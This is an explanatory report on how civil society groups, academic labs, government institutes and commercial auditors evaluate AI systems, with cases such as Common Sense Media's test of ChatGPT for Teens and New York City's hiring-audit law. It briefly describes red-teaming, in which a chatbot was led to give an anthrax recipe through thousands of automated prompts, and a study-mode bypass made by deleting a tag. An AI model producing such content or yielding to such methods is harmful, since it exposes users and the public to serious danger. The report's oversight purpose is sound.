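# Civil society organizations as evaluators of AI systems: their legitimacy and capacity

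## Evaluating an AI system from outside the company that built it

Advocacy groups, academic labs, government institutes and commercial auditors test AI systems, as do the companies that build them. Some of these outside evaluators are civil society organizations, which are non-profit bodies, separate from the state, that pursue a public purpose. They cannot order a developer to change anything, and they often have no more access to a system than an ordinary customer. Their influence depends on the quality of their tests and on whether parents, reporters, lawmakers and the developer believe the results.

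In October 2026 Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, published a test of ChatGPT for Teens. OpenAI had launched this version of its chatbot in August and had promised to alert parents when a child might be in serious danger. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) reports that a tester posing as a 13-year-old, on a new account with a linked parent, wrote that she had cut herself before and wanted to go further. She stayed on the subject for 15 minutes, and the parent received no alert. A 30-minute conversation about planning suicide on another account also produced no alert, nor did conversations of up to an hour about self-harm or hiding an eating disorder.

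The testers worked for the Youth AI Safety Institute, which Common Sense Media set up in May 2026 with a yearly budget of $20 million, according to Hendrix (2026) in *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute*. They had already tested ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts in July and early August, and after the launch they ran many of the same prompts again, more than 4,000 in all. For prompts that clinical reviewers said called for a crisis resource, the share of replies naming a hotline fell from 33% before the launch to 23% afterwards. Referrals to a medical or mental health professional fell from 68% to 58%. ChatGPT still refused sexual roleplay, and it more often urged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult. Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* requires a product to catch at least 95% of clear crisis disclosures. ChatGPT fell below the institute's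 threshold on three of the five severe harms, and the institute rated it an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18.

Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed the findings and said the testing did not reflect how its teen safeguards work. After the tests, the company also disclosed that its alerts can take several hours to start working on a newly linked account, which could explain the 15 minutes without an alert. Fowler answered that alerts had also failed well after that window. The delay also does not obviously explain the drop in hotline referrals. Four alerts arrived during the wider testing, all on accounts with weeks of conversation about sensitive subjects. The institute inferred that alerts depend more on an account's history than on the gravity of any one message, which OpenAI's engineers could check directly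 but the testers could not.

### Evaluation, audit and red-teaming

An evaluation is an empirical test of how an AI system behaves, what it can do or what harm it can cause. An audit is an evaluation that compares a system, or a company's practices, with a stated standard or claim. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) defines an audit similarly, as a check of performance against expected behavior. The ChatGPT test had elements of both. Counting how many replies name a hotline is an evaluation. OpenAI had also said that ChatGPT should not encourage emotional dependence in teenagers. When a tester wrote that her friends thought she talked to the chatbot too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me." Comparing such replies with OpenAI's statement is an audit.

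Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail. Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, a report from the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a nonprofit in Washington, observes that the term covers two different exercises. Some red teams look for unforeseen harms, which requires a broad mix of testers who are free to choose what they try. Others check whether a particular safeguard works, which requires specialists and a fixed protocol. The institute found a small failure of the second kind in ChatGPT's study mode, which is supposed to guide students through a problem instead of solving it. Parents can set hours during which the mode applies, but a teenager could get out of it by deleting the tag "@study" from the start of a message. One success like this proves that a safeguard can fail. Measuring how often it fails in ordinary use requires counting failures over many conversations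 and repeating the prompts, since a chatbot may answer the same prompt differently each time.

The terminology for outside evaluation is not settled. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) reserves "audit" for work in which the auditor has formal access to the system and reaches a definite outcome, such as a pass or a fail. By that definition, testing a system from an ordinary account is not an audit, however careful the work. Raji and colleagues note the same convention, although they credit nonprofits, journalists and academics with exposing many of the worst failures of automated systems. The definition matters once a law requires an audit, because the narrow meaning can exclude most civil society organizations.

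Sources also disagree about whether an outsider paid by the developer counts as a third party. Developers run first-party tests, and clients run second-party tests, as when a public agency checks a facial recognition product for bias before buying it. A third-party evaluator neither built nor bought the system. In 2018 Facebook hired the nonprofit Business for Social Responsibility to assess the human rights effects of the company's entry into Myanmar, and Raji and colleagues cite this as a third-party audit. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) classes the developer's contractors as second parties and reserves "third party" for organizations with no contract. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) would call Business for Social Responsibility an "external" auditor, because Facebook hired it. So readers cannot tell from the label "third party" who paid for a published test.

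### The model and the product

An AI model is the trained network that turns an input into an output. The app a teenager opens on a phone is a product that combines a model with many other components. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* points out that the teen version is "not a separate app or model". It is a collection of settings, standing instructions to the model, interface features and classifiers (programs that sort messages or accounts into categories) that ChatGPT turns on for accounts known or suspected to belong to people aged 13 to 17.

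A model and the product built around it can respond differently to the same user. OpenAI says that it can estimate a user's age from behavior and move a teenager who signed up as an adult into the teen version. Over a week, the testers sent about 1,000 prompts from adult accounts. They mentioned puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, and eventually wrote that they were 13. The model replied with a description of what people are like at 13, but the accounts remained adult accounts. Testing the model alone would have shown that it could recognize the user's age and respond to it, but would not have revealed that the teen protections never came on.

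Torney, who runs AI assessments at the institute, writes in *Making AI safety evaluations smarter* that most evaluations test the model alone. Evaluators send their prompts through an API, an interface that lets one program talk to another, because this is cheap and works at scale, whereas real accounts have sign-up steps and limits meant to keep automated programs out. But the API route often leaves out the standing instructions, crisis procedures, memory of earlier conversations and parental settings, so evaluators can end up scoring a version of the product that no teenager has used.

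An earlier test of ChatGPT shows why that choice matters. For *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* (2025), researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning watchdog group, created accounts for three imaginary 13-year-olds and used each to send ChatGPT 20 prompts about suicide and self-harm, eating disorders, and alcohol and drugs. They then sent all 60 prompts 20 times through the API and judged 53% of the 1,200 replies harmful. That percentage came only from the API, while the vivid examples, such as a suicide plan within 65 minutes, came from the accounts. The percentage is good evidence about the model but weaker evidence about how often a 13-year-old with an account would have received a harmful reply, though the group also reported that ChatGPT had no effective age checks or parental controls at sign-up. PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs,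 alcohol and suicide* reports that the Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of the conversations and found that the chatbot usually gave warnings before providing detailed and personal plans.

Products also change, often without notice. A full assessment can take weeks, Torney writes, and the product may behave differently by the time the assessment is published. The institute was lucky with ChatGPT for Teens, because OpenAI announced a launch date and the testers already had results from before the launch. But OpenAI switched the new features on gradually, so the testers had to confirm that their accounts had them.

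The harm also depends on who is reading. A strict diet plan may not harm a healthy adult, but one of the imaginary 13-year-olds in the 2025 test was fixated on losing weight, and the chatbot gave her a dangerously restrictive plan within 20 minutes. Testers have to think of such a user in advance to find this problem. Torney concedes that a researcher with a test account can't fully imitate a teenager who uses the product every day. Slow effects such as growing dependence are probably the hardest to detect this way.

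Tests before release are still useful because, unlike tests of a product already in use, they can show what a model is capable of while the developer can still hold it back.

### Why outsiders test, and why one might doubt them

Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reports that Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of the testing organization Humane Intelligence, complained at a 2024 workshop that AI companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". A developer's staff may judge their own product more leniently than outsiders would, as the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration points out in *Independent Evaluations* (2024). Another worry is that a developer may suppress unfavorable findings. Raji and colleagues recall that Google dismissed researchers on its internal AI team and blocked them from publishing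 criticism of large language models, a technology that turned out to be central to its product plans.

Published evaluations give some support to this. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers issued with new models and 248 later sources, most of them by third parties. It scored each from 0 to 3 for how much detail it gave on matters such as bias, privacy and environmental cost. Developers averaged 0.77 and third parties 2.64. Some of the gap comes from the method. The team searched for third-party studies by topic, so the studies it found covered the topic they were scored on, while a developer's report scored zero for every topic it left out. The scores also measure detail and are weak evidence of whether a test was sound. The paper's interviews are perhaps more telling. One person at a for-profit developer said that such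 evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

Another reason for outside tests is that insiders may never look for a given harm. A company that sells software to police forces will naturally test for what those forces want, and the people they police are not its customers. Official testers can have the same blind spot. Raji and colleagues describe how the US standards agency NIST tested facial recognition systems for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. An outside project, the Algorithmic Justice League's Gender Shades audit, drew attention to them. Asian and African American people turned out to be up to 100 times as likely as white men to be misidentified. NIST had built none of these systems, but independence from the makers was not enough, because a tester also has to think of looking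 for the harm.

Independence also matters for public trust, which NTIA thinks cannot last without it. Common Sense Media's institute has taken car safety as its model. Duffy writes in *Child safety lab launching 'independent crash testing' for AI tools* that independent crash tests began in the mid-1990s and pushed manufacturers into changes that save thousands of lives a year. The comparison is attractive, but a chatbot changes much more after it is tested than a car does, even within a month.

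The first doubt about outside evaluation is that evaluators lack information. Outsiders can send a model a thousand prompts, but they cannot tell from the replies how much energy its training consumed or what the company paid the people who labeled its data. Only about 8% of the developers' reports that Reuel and colleagues examined included any information about that labor, and third parties had published almost nothing about it.

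Outside evaluators also have their own incentives. An auditor who depends on a developer for the next contract has a reason to be lenient, and an advocacy group that wants a new law has a reason to find something alarming. The Youth AI Safety Institute discloses that its funders include makers of some of the products it rates, and says it alone controls its results.

The most serious doubt, to my mind's eye of a worried regulator, would be false reassurance.

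The facial recognition company Clearview AI advertised itself as "100% accurate across all demographic groups," citing a method it credited to the American Civil Liberties Union. Raji and colleagues object that accuracy was never the whole complaint, since Clearview also faced legal action over how it had collected its photos of faces. The accuracy test had become a way to deflect criticism of that collection. In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (September 2026), CDT argues that a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools is too narrow in scope to have changed employers' behavior much. It also warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people.

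### Capacity, credibility and legitimacy

Arguments about the quality of an evaluator often confuse capacity, credibility and legitimacy. Capacity is the skill, staff, data, computing power and time needed to carry out a sound test and repeat it. Credibility is how far the findings deserve belief. Legitimacy, of which there are rival theories, is an evaluator's standing to judge a system publicly and have that judgment taken into account. A developer's own testing team is the clearest example of capacity without much credibility. It can see the whole system, and NTIA considered internal evaluations more mature than independent ones in 2024, although the comments it cited for this came largely from industry associations. The team may well be right about its product, but a parent who reads the results can't easily tell, because the company that gains from a good result also decides which results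 to publish.

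## Who evaluates: advocacy groups, academic labs, government institutes and commercial auditors

A developer's own testers work on what the company assigns them, but outside evaluators get their assignments in other ways, which explains much of what they test. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) reviews 341 academic audits from 2018 to 2022, along with work by civil society groups, journalists, regulators, law firms and consultancies. It divides auditors by whether they have a contract with the company they audit. Auditors under contract have a client and a defined task, while those without one choose their own targets, usually because of a harm to people they care about. Auditors without a contract also tend to have trouble getting information and are more vulnerable if the company retaliates or attacks their methods.

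Advocacy groups and most academic labs work without a contract, while commercial auditors work under one. Government institutes sign agreements with developers, but taxpayers cover the cost.

### Advocacy groups

Advocacy groups campaign for changes in law or company conduct, and testing gives them evidence to use. Common Sense Media is unusually well funded for such a group. Its Youth AI Safety Institute has $20 million a year, about twice the 2026 budget of the US government's center for testing AI models, which is about $10 million according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

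Common Sense Media tests chatbots on its own initiative. It answers to its board and donors, and less formally to the parents who rely on its ratings. It has no legal power over OpenAI. Advocacy groups such as Common Sense Media and the Center for Countering Digital Hate mostly test consumer products, and they design their tests around a population they want to protect.

An evaluation can also target a law. Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit with paying members, is best known for testing cars and appliances. According to Consumer Reports' *NYC Algorithmic Transparency Law is Falling Short of Its Goals*, its researchers worked with colleagues at Cornell University and the Data & Society Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the social effects of technology, to find out whether a New York City law on hiring software was useful to job seekers. As part of this work, Consumer Reports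 emailed employers to ask whether they had posted any documents that the team had missed. Twenty-six employers replied, although they had no duty to do so.

### Academic labs

University researchers choose their own questions, within limits that funders, ethics boards and peer reviewers set, and their topics vary widely. Birhane and colleagues' collection includes studies of YouTube's comment moderation, of the models that the US tax authority uses to pick returns for audit, and of GPT-3, an early large language model. One team ran workshops with families and front-line workers to learn how child welfare algorithms affected them. Advocacy groups might have run those workshops too, but few would have studied the tax models.

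Academics can't compel a company to open its system, so they sometimes test a stand-in. One audit of Proctorio, a program that watches students during online exams, examined the open-source software Proctorio had built its product on. Testing a stand-in can reveal a real problem early, but it gives weaker evidence about the product itself because the company may have changed or added components.

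A university does have people to do the work. For the New York study, published as *Null Compliance* (2024), the Cornell team recruited 155 students from a large lecture class in return for extra credit. After an hour of training, each student searched for the documents of four employers, spending no more than 30 minutes on each. That comes to at most about 310 hours of searching, which a small advocacy group would find hard to staff. To protect the students from any consequences, the researchers did not have them apply for jobs, so the students could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

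### Government institutes

The AI Security Institute in London says it has a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It is part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), so it answers to ministers and through them to Parliament. DSIT reports that the institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and has access agreements with the major companies that build such models. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

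The institute studies very different risks from Common Sense Media: whether models can help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, whether they can manipulate people, and whether they might evade human control. The New York Times describes four of the institute's experts trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused at first, but it eventually gave them a recipe after they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts. The same red team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. The institute passes such findings to the companies, which try to fix the problem and report back.

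The British institute is not a regulator, and it tests a model before release only if the developer agrees. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it withheld from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access, and it published findings only six days after the announcement. This happened so quickly because Anthropic wanted the test.

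Accounts differ on how much the institute sees of AI companies' work. It advertises "privileged access to their development approaches", but The New York Times reports that its researchers get no information about how companies create and train the top models. Both could be true, since the institute's phrase is vague enough to cover conversations with a company's engineers. The institute also shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies. Parents and reporters can read Common Sense Media's published findings on ChatGPT, but they have to take much of the institute's work on trust.

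Three years after it opened, the institute still has to ask developers for their consent. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST in the Department of Commerce. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* estimates that the British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The funding gap may be wider. The New York Times reports $10 million for CAISI, and the British institute's £66 million is nearly nine times that at the newspaper's exchange rate.

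CAISI also depends on voluntary agreements, which Anthropic and OpenAI first signed in 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026 that provide for tests before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the two older agreements had been renegotiated to match the commerce secretary's directives and President Trump's AI action plan. The change of administration therefore altered the terms of access as well as the center's name.

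#### New governments, new names

Both bodies began with "safety" in their names. Rishi Sunak, a Conservative prime minister, founded the British one in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Labour government that succeeded his renamed it in February 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced the new name, a team on criminal misuse of AI, and an agreement with Anthropic on using AI to help the economy grow. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, the UK government (2025) said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which others were dealing with.

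Peter Kyle, the minister responsible, insisted that the institute's work would not change. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization that studies data and AI, disagreed. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, he worried that the cut would leave a whole range of harms unaddressed. The government institute still does some research on AI's effects on society, and in 2025 it published a study of how chatbots can shift people's political opinions. But civil society has done some of its best-known testing on bias, such as the Gender Shades audit of facial recognition, and the government's decision leaves more of this work to outside groups.

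In the United States, the Biden administration's AI Safety Institute became CAISI in June 2025. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission. The center has since changed its name again. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that an executive order of September 29, 2026 told federal agencies to use the term "Super Intelligence" for AI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* accordingly describes a body that tests "SI systems" and serves as industry's main point of contact in the government. The ten-member international network of such institutes has also dropped "safety" from its title, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

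CAISI's change of name need not have affected its tests, but what happened to it in the spring of 2026 was more serious. Transformer reports that in April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher chosen to lead the center, four days into the job, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic. In May the Department of Commerce took down a section of its website about the new testing agreements without explanation. In June the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments of models. Senator Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to two White House officials about reports of that order (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). The center's tests may have been as good in July as in May, but the public could no longer read its assessments. A minister cannot stop an advocacy group from publishing in this way, although a large donor perhaps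 could.

### Commercial auditors

A commercial auditor works under a contract, so the client decides what the auditor examines and usually what happens to the results. *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, published by Fathom, an organization that promotes independent assurance of AI, includes interviews with several people in the business. One of them, Rumman Chowdhury, who now runs Humane Intelligence PBC, describes a client in the car industry that worried an AI assistant might distract drivers. No existing test covered that risk, so her company had to invent one.

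Chowdhury also says that in every engagement she helps the client define what "good" means. This is sensible if the aim is to improve a product, but it is less reassuring to an outsider, because the company being audited helps write the standard. Shea Brown, founder of the audit firm BABL AI, pities clients because they cannot tell which auditors can do the work. There is no accreditation, so large companies tend to call one of a few familiar names.

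Some clients hire commercial auditors to reassure buyers or insurers, and others because a law requires it. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines, those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, to pay for an independent audit every year and give the auditor access to relevant data and premises. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) dates this duty to 2024. The duty covers AI where the platform relies on it, for instance to recommend posts. Advocacy groups have no comparable right of access. However, because the platform picks and pays the auditor, Birhane and colleagues class these "independent auditors" as internal ones.

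### What New York City's hiring law produced

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best test so far of whether an audit requirement works. The City Council passed it in 2021, and when it took effect in July 2023 it was the first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, employers may not use an automated tool for hiring or promotion without a bias audit and the required notices. An independent auditor must repeat the audit every year, and the employer must post a summary online.

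The central number in such an audit is the impact ratio. The auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selects, then divides it by the highest group's share. If a tool advances 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. Under a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer that posts a ratio of 0.5 still complies with it, though it may be violating other laws. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the city also let auditors decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

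Employers have a lot of influence over whether the law applies to them. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it override other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could use identical software and have different duties because one says its recruiters give the score less weight.

The Cornell students searched in October and November 2023. Their 391 employers were drawn at random from a list mainly of firms that had hired recent Cornell graduates, so the results apply more to professional jobs than to jobs in warehouses or restaurants. The researchers checked what the students found and removed documents that only looked like audits.

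| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents. An employer with no audit on its website may be breaking the law, but it may also not use such a tool, think its tool falls outside the law, still be looking for an auditor, or have posted the audit where a student couldn't find it in half an hour. The study therefore can't show that some 95% of employers were breaking the law. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider can count the employers that comply but not those that break the law. Of the 26 employers that answered Consumer Reports' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer said it had stopped using such tools for New York jobs, though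 it used them elsewhere.

The published results were also suspiciously good. Of 386 impact ratios, only nine fell below 0.8. In a companion study, auditors told the team's colleagues that many, if not most, of the tools on the market would fail that threshold. Several auditors had clients that paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had posted an audit with ratios below 0.8 and taken it down before the students started. Employers have an obvious motive to withhold an unfavorable audit, because it could become evidence in a discrimination case that costs much more than the city's fine, which is at most about $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. The researchers could not prove that employers were hiding bad results, but given the interviews, that is more likely than nearly every tool in use being fair.

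Even the audits that employers posted were incomplete. City rules let an auditor leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, since small numbers give unreliable ratios. About a fifth of the ratios were missing for this reason, most of them for indigenous groups. The statistical reason is sound, but an applicant from a small minority may learn nothing from the audit.

Later counts were also low for a city with so many employers. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites 19 published audits in the law's first six months. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that a crowd-sourced tracker listed 25 companies by September 2024, two of which had since removed their audits. These counts used different methods and probably missed some audits.

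In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, an elected official who audits public agencies, published a review of how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025. State auditors called the city's 311 hotline with test complaints about hiring tools. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the calls never reached the department responsible. One caller was told to complain to the employer.

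The Comptroller's auditors also repeated the department's review of 32 companies that had posted bias audits. They found at least 17 potential violations, where the department had found one problem. According to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these concerned the quality of the audits, their data and methods, the independence of the companies' auditors, and how employers had posted the results. Timko and Schmidt's firm sells bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, but DLA Piper, which advises employers, gives the same figures. Because every company in the sample had posted an audit, the findings don't cover employers that posted none.

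The department has the power to fine, but it had taken its 32 companies from publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, which had no legal power. *Null Compliance* had assumed that the department could act only on complaints. The Comptroller concluded that the department could look for violations on its own initiative but rarely did. The department said that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it lacked resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint or to investigate all of the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

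### Audit duties for AI developers

Local Law 144 made employers responsible for audits, but most employers lease their software from a vendor, and neither they nor their auditors normally see the vendor's training data. Newer American requirements avoid this problem by making the developer responsible. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes Illinois SB 315, signed in July 2026, as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028. A company that builds one of the world's most powerful models will also find it harder than a New York employer to argue that it isn't covered.

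The White House has moved sooner, but by voluntary agreement. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, a month after the hiring deadline. The first auditors may therefore have to agree with their clients on what to check, much as Chowdhury does now. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) cautions that there is still little expert consensus on which risks matter most, and that many tests do not reliably measure what their designers want.

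Both measures will create paid work for auditors. Whether the public learns from them depends on what the companies have to publish and whether anyone checks the audits, and the checking in New York was weak.

### Organizations that do not fit neatly

Technical nonprofits are the hardest to classify. METR and Transluce count as civil society organizations, but they have no members, and their main work is testing or studying AI models rather than campaigning. In their skills and the systems they test or study, they are closer to the British institute than to Consumer Reports. Their access can be better than either's. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that six METR staff now had access much like an employee's. METR is a poor example of civil society in the sense of ordinary people organizing to hold a company to account, but unlike staff at a government institute or a commercial firm, its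 staff do not answer to a minister or to shareholders.

A university lab that takes money from AI companies is still an academic lab, since the university employs its staff and the researchers can usually publish. But the funding may affect which studies get done. *Null Compliance* cites research suggesting that firms have an incentive to share data when they expect a favorable result, so a lab could report every finding honestly and still produce a flattering collection of studies. Birhane and colleagues also found that some academic audits have authors who work for technology companies. For such work, it makes more sense to ask who paid for the study and who supplied the data than to rely on the university's name.

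Humane Intelligence PBC is a public-benefit company (PBC), a business whose charter commits it to a public purpose alongside profit. Because it can make money for its owners, it belongs with the commercial auditors rather than civil society organizations, however sincere its mission. Some public-benefit companies both evaluate AI systems and sell software for monitoring them. This gives them a conflict of interest that a firm that only audits doesn't have, because a client that does badly in the evaluation is a likely customer for the software.

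Journalists also test AI systems, and do so without a contract, but many work for businesses and few would describe themselves as evaluators. A newsroom answers to its editors and readers. Newsrooms also check other people's tests, which other kinds of evaluator seldom do. The Associated Press did this with the Center for Countering Digital Hate's work on ChatGPT. But reporters make compromises too. The New York Times agreed, for safety reasons, not to name the chatbot that had produced the anthrax recipe, so its readers don't know which model failed.

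| Kind of evaluator | Who sets the mandate | Funds | Powers | Typical targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advocacy group (Common Sense Media, Consumer Reports) | Its own board | Donations, grants, members' fees; $20 million a year for the Youth AI Safety Institute | None beyond publishing and campaigning | Consumer products; how companies follow a law |
| Academic lab (the Cornell team) | The researchers, within limits set by funders and ethics boards | Grants and university money, sometimes from companies | None beyond publishing | Algorithms, datasets, public-sector systems, the effects of laws |
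| Technical nonprofit (METR, Transluce) | Its own board, with access terms agreed with developers | Mostly grants and donations | None; access depends on developers | Advanced models and developers' safety claims |
| Government institute (UK AI Security Institute, CAISI) | Ministers or the administration | Taxes; £66 million a year in the UK, about $10 million in the US in 2026 | None to compel tests; access by voluntary agreement | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control |
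| Commercial auditor (BABL AI, Humane Intelligence PBC) | The client's contract, sometimes because a law requires an audit | Fees from the client | Whatever the contract or the law provides | Hiring tools, large platforms, companies' own AI products |

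## What makes an evaluator legitimate

No one elected the evaluators described so far. When Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk, OpenAI could have asked what right a nonprofit had to judge its product. That question is about legitimacy and would arise even if all the test results were correct.

### What the word means

Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, distinguish two senses of "legitimacy". An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, and in the sociological sense if people widely believe it has that right.

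Evaluators don't rule anyone, so they need only the standing to judge a system and be heard. Buchanan and Keohane's idea of a "content-independent" reason helps make this precise. A club member who has agreed to the club's rules has a reason to follow them whatever she thinks of any particular rule. Similarly, a developer has a reason to look into a legitimate evaluator's finding and answer it before knowing whether it is right, but has no duty to agree with it.

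Legal authority is different from legitimacy. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 813, a California law of September 2026 that lets the state designate an organization as an "independent verification organization" if it demonstrates expertise, independence and documented methods. The law doesn't oblige any developer to hire one. Parents could still reasonably doubt a designated evaluator's judgment, much as New Yorkers could doubt the implausibly good audits produced under the city's hiring law. An organization can also be legitimate without a legal mandate. *Constructing and contesting legitimacy and accountability in polycentric regulatory regimes* (Black, 2008) gives the example of the Forest Stewardship Council, an accreditation body that many companies in the forestry trade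 accept.

Legitimacy is distinct from credibility and popularity. Credibility belongs to findings, and an evaluator without legitimacy can still be right. *Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2016) defines legitimacy as perceived appropriateness and leaves likeability to the study of reputation. In a survey by Fathom, cited by Kalkar and colleagues, 67% of Americans had a positive impression of independent verification organizations. Fathom promotes the idea, and hardly any such organizations exist yet, so the figure measures the concept's appeal rather than any particular evaluator's legitimacy.

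In Buchanan and Keohane's analysis, accountability requires standards, information about whether someone has met them, and the power to penalize those who fail. An organization can meet these requirements and still answer to the wrong people. Buchanan and Keohane argue that the World Bank was long highly accountable to its biggest donor countries. Similarly, a commercial auditor is accountable to a client that may not hire it again. Legitimacy can also exist without accountability. Black observes that a practicing Catholic regards the Pope as legitimate although the Pope doesn't answer to her.

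### Why people accept bodies that nobody elected

*Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995) distinguishes pragmatic, moral and cognitive legitimacy. Pragmatic legitimacy comes from the audience's self-interest, as when a developer welcomes an evaluator whose approval will help it sell to banks. Moral legitimacy comes from a judgment that the activity is right. Parents, for example, may think somebody ought to check chatbots for children's sake. An organization has cognitive legitimacy when people take it for granted. Consumer Reports has probably reached that point with cars, though not with AI. Large companies habitually turn to the same few audit firms, which also looks like cognitive legitimacy and shows that a familiar name can win acceptance before anyone has checked the work.

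According to Black, acceptance out of self-interest is the most fragile kind and acceptance out of habit the most durable. Most evaluators of AI are too new to be accepted out of habit.

Black's own subject is non-state regulators, organizations that try to change companies' behavior without a legal mandate. They need legitimacy more than state agencies do, because they have no law to fall back on when a company ignores them. People judge them on four grounds:

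- constitutional: whether they follow written rules and fair procedures
- justice: whether they pursue the right ends
- functional: whether they have expertise and get results
- democratic: whether they represent people or let them take part

Whether people accept an organization also depends on its role. Black notes that people may accept a campaigning organization as a lobbyist but not as a regulator. Parents could trust Common Sense Media to argue for a child safety law but wonder whether it should grade chatbots.

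Deephouse and colleagues draw a related distinction between challenges to an organization's performance and challenges to its values. OpenAI was challenging performance when it objected that the ChatGPT testing did not reflect how its teen safeguards work. That kind of objection does not affect a nonprofit's right to test ChatGPT.

### When they deserve to be accepted

Whether people accept an evaluator doesn't settle whether they should, since they can accept a bad one and ignore a good one. One set of standards for legitimacy comes from debates about the European Union, whose institutions are remote from voters. *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (Schmidt, 2010) starts from the political scientist Fritz Scharpf's distinction between input legitimacy, which comes from citizens' participation and representation, and output legitimacy, which comes from policies that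 solve problems. Schmidt adds "throughput" legitimacy, which depends on how accountable, transparent, efficient and open to consultation an institution's decision-making process is.

For an evaluator, input would mean giving the people affected by a system a say in what to test. A good process would include publishing the methods and hearing the developer's reply. Output would be true findings and, with luck, safer products. Scharpf thought the EU had to rely mainly on output because Europeans lacked the shared identity that input requires. A technical nonprofit such as METR similarly has to rely mainly on output, because it has no members.

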